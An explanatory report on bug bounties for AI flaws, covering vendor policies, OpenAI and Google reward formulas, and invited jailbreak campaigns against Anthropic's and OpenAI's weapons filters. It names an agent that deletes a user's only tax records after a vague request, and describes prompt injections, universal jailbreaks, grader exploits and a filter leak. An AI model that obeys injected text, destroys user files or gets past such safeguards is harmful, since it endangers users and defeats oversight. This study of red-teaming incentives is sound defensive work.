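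| A vague request makes the agent delete the user's only tax records | Possibly accepted as another harmful action by an agent | Probably rejected, as nobody attacked the user | Probably rejected, for the same reason |

The prompt injection shows how much a numerical threshold can matter. It succeeded in seven of 20 attempts, or 35%, but an attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed seven times or fewer in about 13% of such trials. The researcher could reasonably run more attempts before giving up. She could also improve the attack, as Radware did on the day it reported ShadowLeak.

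The loss of the tax records may be the most serious of the four for the person affected, but it is also the one where it is least certain whether a report would qualify. A researcher would have the best chance with OpenAI if she showed that ordinary requests often led to permanent deletion, since a single accident might look like a fluke.

### What 264 vendors accept

These companies have unusually detailed rules. Piao and colleagues surveyed 264 vendors from nine lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner, and found no public reporting channel for 96 of them (36%). They searched bounty platforms, the standard files in which websites publish security contacts, and the web, and then checked each company's own site. They may have missed a few channels, but they pointed out that anyone with a flaw to report would probably have missed those too.

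Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI issues in their policies. Among companies that provide generative AI models, the proportion was 48%. Vendors of data science and machine learning platforms were the least likely to have any channel, and 68% had none.

The researchers divided the relevant text of the 48 policies into 422 passages. Two of the researchers independently classified a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, after which one classified the rest. They then counted how often the policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope, and the table gives some of the counts.

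| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
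| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts or actions) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages rest on very few policies. If one more vendor accepted reports of hallucinations, the share would double from 14% to 29%. The counts also include only explicit mentions, so they don't show how the 115 vendors whose own policies had not been updated for AI handle AI flaws. Some of those vendors do deal with them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

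Some figures in the paper's text are also inconsistent. The introduction gives 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, while the results section gives 42% and 14%. The counts in the table support 45% and 14%. These errors don't affect the main finding that vendors readily accept familiar security failures and the theft of their models but often reject flaws in a model's output.

Policies also change quickly. The researchers tracked changes up to August 2025 and listed OpenAI among the vendors that sent AI issues to an unpaid channel. OpenAI has since launched its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some of these issues.

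### Why vendors exclude flaws

Vendors most often excluded reports for lack of demonstrable impact, a reason Piao and colleagues found in eight vendors' policies. Asana, for example, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven vendors regarded the reported behaviour as expected, five said such flaws could not be reproduced consistently, and four considered the risk low. Only two said the flaws could not be patched, although OpenAI's version of that argument is probably the best known.

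The first two reasons are reasonable grounds for rejecting many individual reports, but weak grounds for excluding a whole type of flaw. A chatbot that invents a film's release date does little harm, but one that invents the safe dose of a medicine may badly hurt the user, even if the developer expected some inventions. A developer could instead ask for evidence of harm in each report, as OpenAI does for unlisted agent behaviour.

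The strongest evidence against the exclusions comes from harm that has already happened. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database and linked about 320 incidents recorded up to December 2024 to vendors in their sample (the paper gives both 319 and 320). Of these, 41% involved discrimination and toxic content (26%) or misinformation (15%), but only 5% of vendors put such problems in scope.

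The researchers' summary that "most public incidents concern content safety" overstates these figures. Two narrower categories, exposure to toxic content and false or misleading information, came to 47% by their count, which is not a majority. The database also depends heavily on news coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot that insults a customer than a data leak that a company quietly repairs. The gap between what harms people and what vendors pay for could therefore be smaller than it looks.

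A bounty buys information that the developer lacks, so a problem's frequency alone doesn't justify paying for a report of it. Every developer already knows that its model sometimes invents facts, and another isolated example adds almost nothing. Evidence that the model regularly gives wrong doses for one drug when asked in Portuguese could be very valuable, because staff may never have checked for that error.

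This suggests paying for patterns rather than single outputs. The winning entry in Twitter's bias contest similarly showed which changes to a face made the cropping model favour it. A pattern measured over several hundred outputs is also easier to verify despite randomness, because staff can repeat the test and check whether the rate is roughly the same. Piao and colleagues recommended that vendors at least provide dedicated channels for reporting content problems and monitor trends, but did not argue that these problems belonged in bounties.

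### Where to send a rejected report

A researcher whose report doesn't qualify for a bounty may still want to tell the developer about the flaw, along with any other developers whose models share it. FLARE-AI, a reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, accepts reports of any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, but offers no reward.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. Someone reporting the deleted tax records would answer yes and then no. Someone reporting the jailbreak that writes fraudulent emails would answer no and then yes if nobody had yet been defrauded. A yes to the third question leads to guidance on contacting the appropriate authorities,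 because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

Only six fields are compulsory, though a reporter can fill in up to 30. She can download the finished report without FLARE-AI storing it, or have it sent to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. The report follows a standard format that the recipients' software can read. This is most useful when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, since she would otherwise have to fill in a different form for each.

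Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or gets flaws repaired sooner. Participation is voluntary, so developers may ignore the reports they receive.

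A researcher who still hopes for a reward should submit the report to the bounty programme first, because sending it to a public database could break the confidentiality rule in OpenAI's security programme.

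## Setting the size of rewards

Most programmes publish reward ranges or maximums. The developer then sets the reward for each qualifying report according to how severe the flaw is, which product it affects and how well the researcher has described it. Some developers also pay more to regular contributors or to people who test new releases.

### How a reward is built

Google's main bounty programme uses a table that sorts flaws by type and by the importance of the system they affect. The top tier, Tier 0, covers systems where a flaw would have global impact. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the table lists maximums, which Google's reviewers adjust for the limits of the attack, how easy it is to exploit and the quality of the report. Adjustments can raise or lower a payout. Piao and colleagues found that Meta's rules list factors that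 reduce it, such as "limited internal access".

OpenAI announced a more explicit formula on 2 November 2026. Severity sets the base reward, which three bonuses then multiply. According to Help Net Security, the base is up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API platform, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding. The bonuses are for a high-quality report, loyalty to the programme and work on a recently launched feature.

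Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives OpenAI's example of a $171,925 reward, which headlines rounded to $172,000. The $100,000 base is multiplied by 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for a good report, then increased by a bonus for the top loyalty tier. Dividing $171,925 by $149,500, the reward before the loyalty bonus, gives a loyalty multiplier of exactly 1.15.

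OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account if the victim clicks once. The reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI almost certainly used the same three multipliers here, since applying them to the $30,000 critical base gives $51,577.50.

| Step | Multiplier | Exceptional finding | One-click account takeover |
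|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Recently launched feature | × 1.30 | $130,000 | $39,000 |
| High-quality report | × 1.15 | $149,500 | $44,850 |
| Top loyalty tier | × 1.15 | $171,925 | $51,577.50 |

The bonuses compound, so they add 72% to the base rather than the 60% that simple addition would give. Both examples are illustrations, and OpenAI had not paid either sum. They also assume that the same person earns every bonus.

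The quality bonus has the clearest purpose. OpenAI wants a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and proves its impact, because this helps engineers develop a fix. But a percentage bonus gives little incentive when rewards are small. At $150 an hour, a 15% bonus on a $500 finding pays for half an hour of work ($75), while the same bonus on a $30,000 finding pays for 30 hours ($4,500). A developer that mostly receives minor reports might get more for its money from a flat bonus for a complete write-up.

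OpenAI pays loyalty bonuses in five tiers. Two researchers who submit equally good reports of the same kind of flaw could receive $149,500 and $171,925 because one has been with the programme longer. The bonus may persuade experienced researchers to stay, but it makes the programme slightly less attractive to experts who have so far worked on other companies' products.

OpenAI plans to pay bonuses for flaws found in new features through short campaigns, each with its own pool of money. Finding a flaw soon after launch protects users who would otherwise be exposed for months. A researcher should check what happens if the pool runs out before her report is approved.

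### From $20,000 to $172,000

OpenAI's advertised maximum reward has risen more than eightfold since 2023, but the maximum is a poor guide to what most researchers could expect. OpenAI first offered up to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", while its Bugcrowd page listed an ordinary range of $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability.

In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for exceptional findings to $100,000. The ordinary range seems to have stayed the same, apart from a temporary bonus. Between 26 March and 30 April, OpenAI doubled the range for certain access-control flaws from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The email agent's faulty web address is a flaw of this kind.

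The November 2026 changes did the reverse, raising ordinary rewards sharply while leaving the base reward for exceptional findings at $100,000. The increase in the maximum to $172,000 comes entirely from bonuses. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, and the account takeover that used to earn $6,500 could now earn $30,000 before any bonus. For most people who report flaws to OpenAI, these increases were a bigger change than the new maximum.

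Ordinary rewards can fall far below the maximum. The security firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let an attacker read private chats, according to Punto Informatico. The publication also described OpenAI's old rewards as rather low compared with those of its competitors. Uzonyi's report of other people's health data appearing in ChatGPT earned $2,000, even though it had the highest priority rating. A researcher deciding whether to spend a month on ChatGPT should estimate her earnings from the ordinary range, particularly since OpenAI decides which findings are exceptional.

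OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet rewarded. It also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days if the new ranges would have paid more, counting base and loyalty awards. This is fair to people who reported promptly. It also encourages prompt reporting, because a researcher who suspects that rewards are about to rise has less reason to keep a flaw to herself if she expects the developer to pay the difference.

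### What safety flaws earn

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays much less. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the maximum at $7,500 in March 2026, for a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue with clear recommended steps or mitigations. OpenAI keeps discretion over the amount. At the time, the ordinary range for security rewards went up to $6,500. Since November, a critical security flaw can earn four times the safety maximum reported in March, and an exceptional one over 13 times that maximum.

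The gap matters most for prompt injections, which could belong to either programme. For example, a researcher might report that hidden text in an email makes an agent forward a user's bank letters. OpenAI may pay no more than $7,500 if its staff treat the report as a safety issue, and up to $30,000 before bonuses if they treat it as a critical security vulnerability. The researcher should therefore describe in detail any access the attacker gains without permission.

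The requirement to recommend mitigations is also harder to meet for a safety flaw. An outsider can often suggest how a website should check permissions, but she has much less information when proposing changes to a model whose training and filters she cannot see. She could still suggest that an agent ask for confirmation before deleting files.

OpenAI pays more for one narrow kind of safety flaw. Its invitation-only biology bounty offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. The table compares this with other published maximums and gives the date each applies to.

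| Programme | What it pays for | Maximum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Exceptional critical vulnerability | $100,000 base; $171,925 in the example with bonuses | November 2026 |
| OpenAI security bounty | Critical vulnerability in a core product | $30,000 base | November 2026 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, by application | Universal jailbreak | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Harmful actions by agents and other listed abuse | $7,500 | March 2026 |
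| Google main programme | Vulnerability in a Tier 0 system | $101,010 | July 2024 |
| Google AI programme | Attacks that affect a victim's data or account, and theft of models | $20,000 | October 2025 |
| Google AI products | Harmful content, reported as product feedback | Nothing | October 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Harmful content | Typically nothing | April 2026 |

SecurityWeek has since reported that Google is restructuring its rewards, so the figures for Google may be out of date. Maximum rewards are also a poor guide to how generous a programme is, because a company could advertise $100,000 and never decide that a finding deserved it.

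Most AI companies that publish their rewards use the same scale for AI flaws as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, excluding private programmes and those that rejected AI reports or paid no money. Twenty of the 33 used the same severity levels and reward ranges for both kinds of flaw. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional vulnerabilities of comparable severity, often because they counted their AI products as core assets. Four paid less, and the researchers suggested that these companies may have considered AI flaws less damaging or easier to find.

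None of the 33 offered more for an AI flaw than for its most severe traditional vulnerability. OpenAI's rewards still fit this pattern, with $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak and $100,000 for an exceptional security finding. The survey provides little evidence about the price of safety flaws, because the AI vulnerabilities that companies accept are mostly security failures. A company that excludes jailbreaks effectively offers nothing for them, but it could still be counted among the 20 with uniform pricing.

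Using one severity scale for all reports is simple and avoids arguments over whether a prompt injection is an AI flaw or an ordinary data leak. It works less well if the scale measures only confidentiality, integrity and availability, the usual concerns of computer security. An agent that deletes a user's only tax records has done serious damage, but the failure might be rated low on a scale built around intruders. Google and Microsoft have both written separate severity guidance for AI. Companies also change their rewards often. Of the 205 AI-related policy changes that Piao and colleagues traced between 2018 and 2025, 36 concerned rewards, and Microsoft's many revisions dealt mainly with how it evaluated and priced reports.

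### Whether higher rewards bring better reports

The best evidence comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised its maximum reward for a Tier 0 vulnerability from $31,337 to $101,010 and left Tier 3 rewards unchanged. Its rewards had barely changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, compared the vulnerabilities reported in the 18 months before the increase with those reported in the six months after. They counted each bug once, however many people had reported it, and left out bugs found through grants and special events.

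For comparison, they also tracked two Google programmes whose published rewards had not changed. A general rise in bug hunting would probably have shown up there too.

Elasticity here measures how strongly researchers responded to changes in rewards. It is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs. The "high merit" bugs in the table came from reports that Google's reviewers had marked as exceptionally good.

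| Bugs | Per month, before | Per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Tier 0 bugs increased most in proportion to their earlier number. Google received three more a month after the reward increase, and the estimated elasticity was 7.24. That estimate rests on very few bugs. The published shares imply about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the reward increase and about 20 in the six months after. The 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4, so the response was probably strong, but the estimate is too imprecise to use for budgeting.

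Wang and colleagues concluded that higher rewards increase reports of high-value bugs much more than reports of bugs in general. Their results support this if "high-value" means a bug in an important system or an exceptionally good report, but not if it means a severe bug. Reports of bugs of high or critical severity had an elasticity of 0.24, barely above the 0.21 for all bugs. This is a concern for developers that set rewards mainly by severity, as OpenAI does. Google raised rewards most steeply for its most important systems, and reports about those systems grew fastest.

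The extra bugs were also expensive. Google's monthly spending, calculated as the number of bugs times the average reward, rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. The increase bought roughly 13 more bugs a month at about $11,500 each, although the average reward was only $4,175, because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received anyway. Raising rewards only for the most valuable flaws avoids much of this cost, so Google's decision to leave Tier 3 rewards unchanged looks sensible.

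The proportion of Tier 2 bugs fell by about half, which suggests that some researchers moved from mid-tier targets to better-paid ones. The shift may be a benefit, since staff spend time on every report. There was no similar fall in Tier 3 bugs.

### Who responded to Google's increase

The number of people submitting their first report each month hardly changed, but a small group of newcomers found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Researchers already in the programme also found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs.

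Wang and colleagues explained this by dividing researchers into professionals and people who come across bugs while using Google's products for other purposes. A professional may move to whichever target pays best. Someone who finds a flaw by accident needs a reward large enough to make writing it up worthwhile, but a higher maximum won't help them find more.

This division probably matters for safety flaws too. The person who discovers that an email agent deletes irreplaceable files may be a user who has lost some. A $100,000 maximum reward would do little to persuade that user to report the flaw, but a short form and a reliable $300 might. The larger sum makes more sense for flaws that take weeks of deliberate searching to find.

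### How far to trust the result

Google didn't assign the higher rewards at random, so something else could have changed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues fitted one trend to the months before the increase and another to the months after, and tested for a sudden jump between them. They estimated a jump of about ten a month for all bugs combined, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero effect. Only the jump in Tier 0 bugs was statistically significant. This method could miss an effect that built up slowly, since a serious bug can take months to find.

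Google Cloud got a separate programme in October 2024, and publicity for it could explain part of the overall increase in bugs. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, the overall number no longer rose, but the numbers of high-merit bugs and bugs in the most important systems still did. A large grant that drew top researchers away from the main programme in December 2024 may have lowered the numbers.

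Average rewards are an imperfect measure of what Google was offering. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose 76% although the published rewards were much the same, presumably because the bugs were more valuable. The averages in the main programme also depended partly on which bugs were reported, so the elasticities mix the effect of higher rewards with a change in the kinds of bugs Google was paying for.

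It is also unclear how much of Google's gain improved security as a whole. Wang and colleagues knew of no major competitor that raised its rewards during the study, so some of the productive newcomers may have left other companies' programmes. If every large developer raised its rewards at once, each might see a smaller benefit than Google did. The study could not show whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs later.

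OpenAI's experience is consistent with Google's but is weaker evidence. Its security bounty had rewarded 209 submissions when OpenAI raised the maximum reward in March 2025. A year later the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The annual rate had nearly doubled, to about 200. But OpenAI also had more products to test by then, and AI tools for finding bugs and writing reports became widespread in 2025. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly to avoid the effect of those tools.

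None of this evidence covers jailbreaks or the other safety flaws that developers have only recently begun to pay people for finding. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which Ho and colleagues found that higher pay worked if people believed that effort would improve their results. Security researchers usually have reason to believe this, but people looking for safety flaws may be less sure if the model answers differently each time and the developer can decide afterwards that the harm was not serious enough to reward. Clearer rules could then motivate them more than a larger reward would.

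### Keeping researchers after the launch

A new bounty attracts attention that soon fades. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using rewards paid between December 2013 and February 2016. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t<sup>0.4</sup>, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. But Twitter's discoveries were nearly constant, and those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

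Maillart and colleagues modelled a researcher's choice, after each bug she finds, of whether to keep searching. She tends to find the easy bugs first, so her chance of finding another falls, although the reward for the next one may be higher. Her expected payoff is that chance multiplied by the reward. Suppose her chance falls by 20% after each find while the reward rises by 10%. Her expected payoff then falls by 12% each time (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). The reward would have to rise by 25% after each find to keep her expected payoff constant.

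Maillart and colleagues found that bugs discovered later in a programme earned more on average, but the chance of finding one fell faster than the rewards rose. Researchers therefore did better by moving to newly launched programmes, and older programmes lost people. Yet a programme needs many searchers, because each person can expect to find only a limited number of its bugs, and someone with different skills may see what others missed. Maillart and colleagues advised platforms to help researchers move between programmes and to plan for the early rush.

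These programmes covered ordinary software, and the decline could reflect a shortage of remaining bugs as well as departing researchers. AI developers have an advantage because each new model or agent feature gives researchers something new to examine. OpenAI's 30% bonus for recent features could recreate some of the interest of a launch, but it could also waste money by paying extra for flaws that researchers would have looked for first anyway. OpenAI could test this by offering the bonus on only some new features.

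A developer could instead start the reward at a set level and raise it by the same amount each day until someone claims it, a proposal by Ozment that Maillart and colleagues describe. Only the first reporter receives the reward. The increases compensate for the growing difficulty of the search, but they can also encourage researchers to delay reporting, which leaves the developer's users exposed for longer. If the reward is $5,000 today and rises by $100 a day, a researcher who already has the flaw could wait 30 days for $8,000. She would expect to earn more by waiting if she thinks there is less than a 37.5% chance that someone else will report it first.

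### Other buyers

Developers compete with exploit brokers for some security vulnerabilities. Brokers buy working attacks to resell, and their offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bounties, according to Wang and colleagues. They are also much more selective about what they buy, so a developer cannot realistically match their prices across the board and mostly does not need to. It can compete instead by paying promptly and predictably and by offering researchers a legal sale rather than a secret one. Maillart and colleagues recommended reducing the uncertainty around payment, partly so that fewer researchers would be tempted by the black market.

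Many safety flaws probably have no such market. Nobody would pay to learn that "clear out my old mail" makes an agent delete its user's tax records, because there is nothing to steal. A jailbreak is more useful to a criminal, but he may find one free online. One he buys might also stop working the next day, because the developer of a hosted model can block a method for every user at once after noticing it.

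There are exceptions. A prompt injection that reliably steals data from a widely used agent works much like a conventional exploit, so the same buyers might want it. A secret universal jailbreak could also be valuable to someone planning serious harm, especially if it worked on a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot block it after release. Developers should be careful about assuming that these flaws have no price because no broker advertises one.

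A developer that is the only buyer can pay very little and still make the best offer, but researchers may then look for something else. A better basis for the reward is what the search costs the researcher. If she could earn $150 an hour elsewhere, a 40-hour search with a one-in-four chance of success would need a reward of $24,000 to break even on average. That is more than three times the $7,500 maximum reported for OpenAI's safety bounty.

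## Running an invited bounty for jailbreaks in dangerous domains

Anthropic and OpenAI pay well above $7,500, mainly through invited campaigns, for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological or chemical weapons. Selected applicants receive a fixed list of forbidden questions and look for one method that gets detailed answers to all of them. The list gives the developer a clear way to judge whether a submission succeeds, which most jailbreak reports lack.

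Anthropic has published far more about its campaigns than OpenAI has about its own. Anthropic's campaigns test filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which check the user's messages and the model's answers and block anything that a written set of rules forbids. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published the following January, describes how Anthropic ran the campaign and what participants found.

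### Choosing the harm and writing the questions

The developer first needs to choose a harm serious enough to justify the expense and narrow enough to test with a few questions. Anthropic's 2024 announcement mentioned cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the bounty's ten questions covered only the weapons. The company's public challenge in February 2025 used eight questions on chemical weapons, and its current programme covers biological threats. Each subject needs its own test because filters that work well for chemistry may do badly on biology.

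Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks because it expects a person without expertise to need help with many steps over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others. The attacker would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time.

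The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal, because a method that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strongest when an attacker already knows most of the process and is missing one step. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic conceded that its protection was weaker where a little guidance would be enough. A developer can look for both complete and partial jailbreaks by paying according to how many questions a method answers, as Anthropic did in 2024.

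The difficulty of the questions matters as much as their number. In the 2024 campaign, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question but only four answered the hardest. A method that would be useful to a real attacker can therefore be missed if it fails on a single very hard question. Sharma and colleagues recommended choosing questions that such an attacker would need answered.

A longer list of questions is also harder to clear. A jailbreak with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would clear a list of ten 11% of the time and a list of five 33% of the time. OpenAI's biology bounties went from ten questions in 2025 to five in April 2026, which probably made the prize easier to win unless the new questions were harder.

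The questions must be safe to show to strangers, so Anthropic chose ones whose wording contained no hazardous information. It also replaced four of its eight questions for later campaigns and gave participants the old ones for practice, along with the marking schemes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions improved.

### Selecting participants and giving them access

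Anthropic received 800 applications for the 2024 campaign and invited 405 people, based on the time they could commit, their experience attacking models and their ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues estimated that 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. At that rate, a developer that wants 100 active participants would need to invite about 220.

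Selecting participants reduces the risk that one will misuse a jailbreak, but it can exclude talented people with no track record. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list for its first biology bounty and asked other applicants for a 150-word plan, which gave unknown researchers some chance to show their ability.

The developer must also decide which version of the system to have tested. Testing before release leaves time for repairs, but the tested version may be very different from the released one. The campaign tested Anthropic's 2024 prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on the Claude.ai website, too much for Anthropic to have realistically sold it. Blocking dangerous requests is much easier when the filters may also block nearly half of everything else.

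Anthropic's next invited campaign came closer to testing a real product, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased filters guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Testing was due to end on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Those four days were enough time to make small adjustments to the filters, but not to redesign them.

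Participants in the current programme attack a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its live filters in place, which they can use free of charge for authorised testing, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Free access to a leading model may attract people who want to use it for other purposes, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

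Anthropic also uses the campaigns to test its monitoring. If a participant gets past the filters and the company's slower checks don't detect the jailbreak, Anthropic has found a second weakness without paying for a separate test.

### Grading the answers

An untrained person cannot tell whether an answer about a weapon is correct, and few experts are available to read thousands of answers. Sharma and colleagues automated the grading. They first collected answers from an unguarded model, which its developer had trained to help without refusing. A language model then listed the key details that those answers usually contained, and another model counted how many of those details appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average.

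Participants found ways to score well without getting much dangerous information. Some submitted very long answers that earned points through length, while others got the model to answer a milder question than the one on the list. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the filters. They excluded 28 of the 113 reports as not applicable. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, but when the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five.

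The pass mark, as a share of the unguarded model's score, can also vary unintentionally between questions. In the February 2025 challenge, participants needed 4 points on both the second and sixth questions. The unguarded model averaged 4.4 on the second and 9.6 on the sixth, so participants had to reach 91% of its score on one and 42% on the other. Anthropic took the scores as evidence that jailbreaks made the model less capable, but noted that participants usually moved on as soon as they passed. The scores of those who did so don't show how much more their methods could have extracted.

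Anthropic later revised the rules to reward more detailed answers. Each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail increased the reward by 5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for methods that answered fewer questions. This gave participants a stronger reason to continue but made early, incomplete findings less valuable.

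The developer must also choose how much feedback to give participants. In most of the 2024 campaign, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed and try one more time. The public challenge let participants use an automated grader repeatedly, and those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A real attacker would have no such grader and might have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Generous feedback therefore tests the filters harder than a real attack by a novice would, which is useful if the developer wants to find weaknesses.

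### Confirming that a method is universal

A participant can pass every question without a universal method by using a different trick for each one. Four participants passed all eight questions in the public challenge. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) classifies one of their methods as universal, one as borderline, and two as not universal. The second was borderline because its finder had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change the method for some other questions.

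OpenAI's rule is stricter and easier to check. It requires one prompt that works on every question from a clean chat, whereas Anthropic accepts a general technique that the user adapts. OpenAI's rule could exclude a technique that takes five minutes to adjust for each question, even though that delay would hardly deter a patient attacker. A developer could allow adjustments but test the finished method on a few questions the participant has never seen.

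The developer should also check which part of the system failed. One report in the 2024 campaign appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that an implementation error had let through up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the filters, which was reasonable in a study of how well the filters recognise danger, but an attacker could still have used the error. A bounty should pay for jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures, which Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report accepted as legitimate vulnerabilities.

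Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale accompanies a HackerOne programme that Anthropic launched in 2026 for reports of these jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5. Each jailbreak is scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

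The framework measures how much a jailbreak helps beyond the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021. It would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw. Such a scale could help a developer pay fairly for narrow but dangerous methods. But the draft does not attach rewards to the levels, and two reviewers could easily disagree about how much a jailbreak helps an expert.

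### What participants earned

Anthropic published enough about its first two large tests to calculate average pay.

| | Invited campaign, 2024 | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| People or teams that passed every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
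| Average pay per hour | $20 | $15 |

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' reports, which could have made the total too high. Their 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so average pay was probably between $13 and $29 an hour. The $95,000 also includes almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about working time.

The 339 participants in the public challenge seem to be only those who passed the first question. Anthropic described them as the people who attempted to jailbreak the system, but its chart shows the same number passing the first question. If other people tried and failed that question, less than 1.2% (4 of 339) of those who attempted the challenge finished it.

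The four participants who finished earned far more than the average of $15 to $20 an hour. They took a mean of 50 hours each, so their combined $55,000 works out to about $275 an hour. Anthropic made a similar calculation for its 2025 bounty, in which a $26,000 reward for a 50-hour search would pay $520 an hour. Only people who succeed earn these rates, so the average is a better guide for a researcher deciding whether to enter.

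Anthropic said it might raise rewards if it learned that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, or if too few people took part. The maximum rose to $35,000 in later campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues did not report total payments for those campaigns, so readers can't calculate whether average pay also rose.

### OpenAI's biology bounties and first-finder prizes

OpenAI opened testing of ChatGPT agent on 29 July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial success.

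OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes from 16 September, but required that the jailbreak not trigger the company's moderation. This is sensible because a real attacker who triggers moderation may lose their account before getting all the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions, covered only the model's use in the Codex desktop app, and listed no prize for using several prompts.

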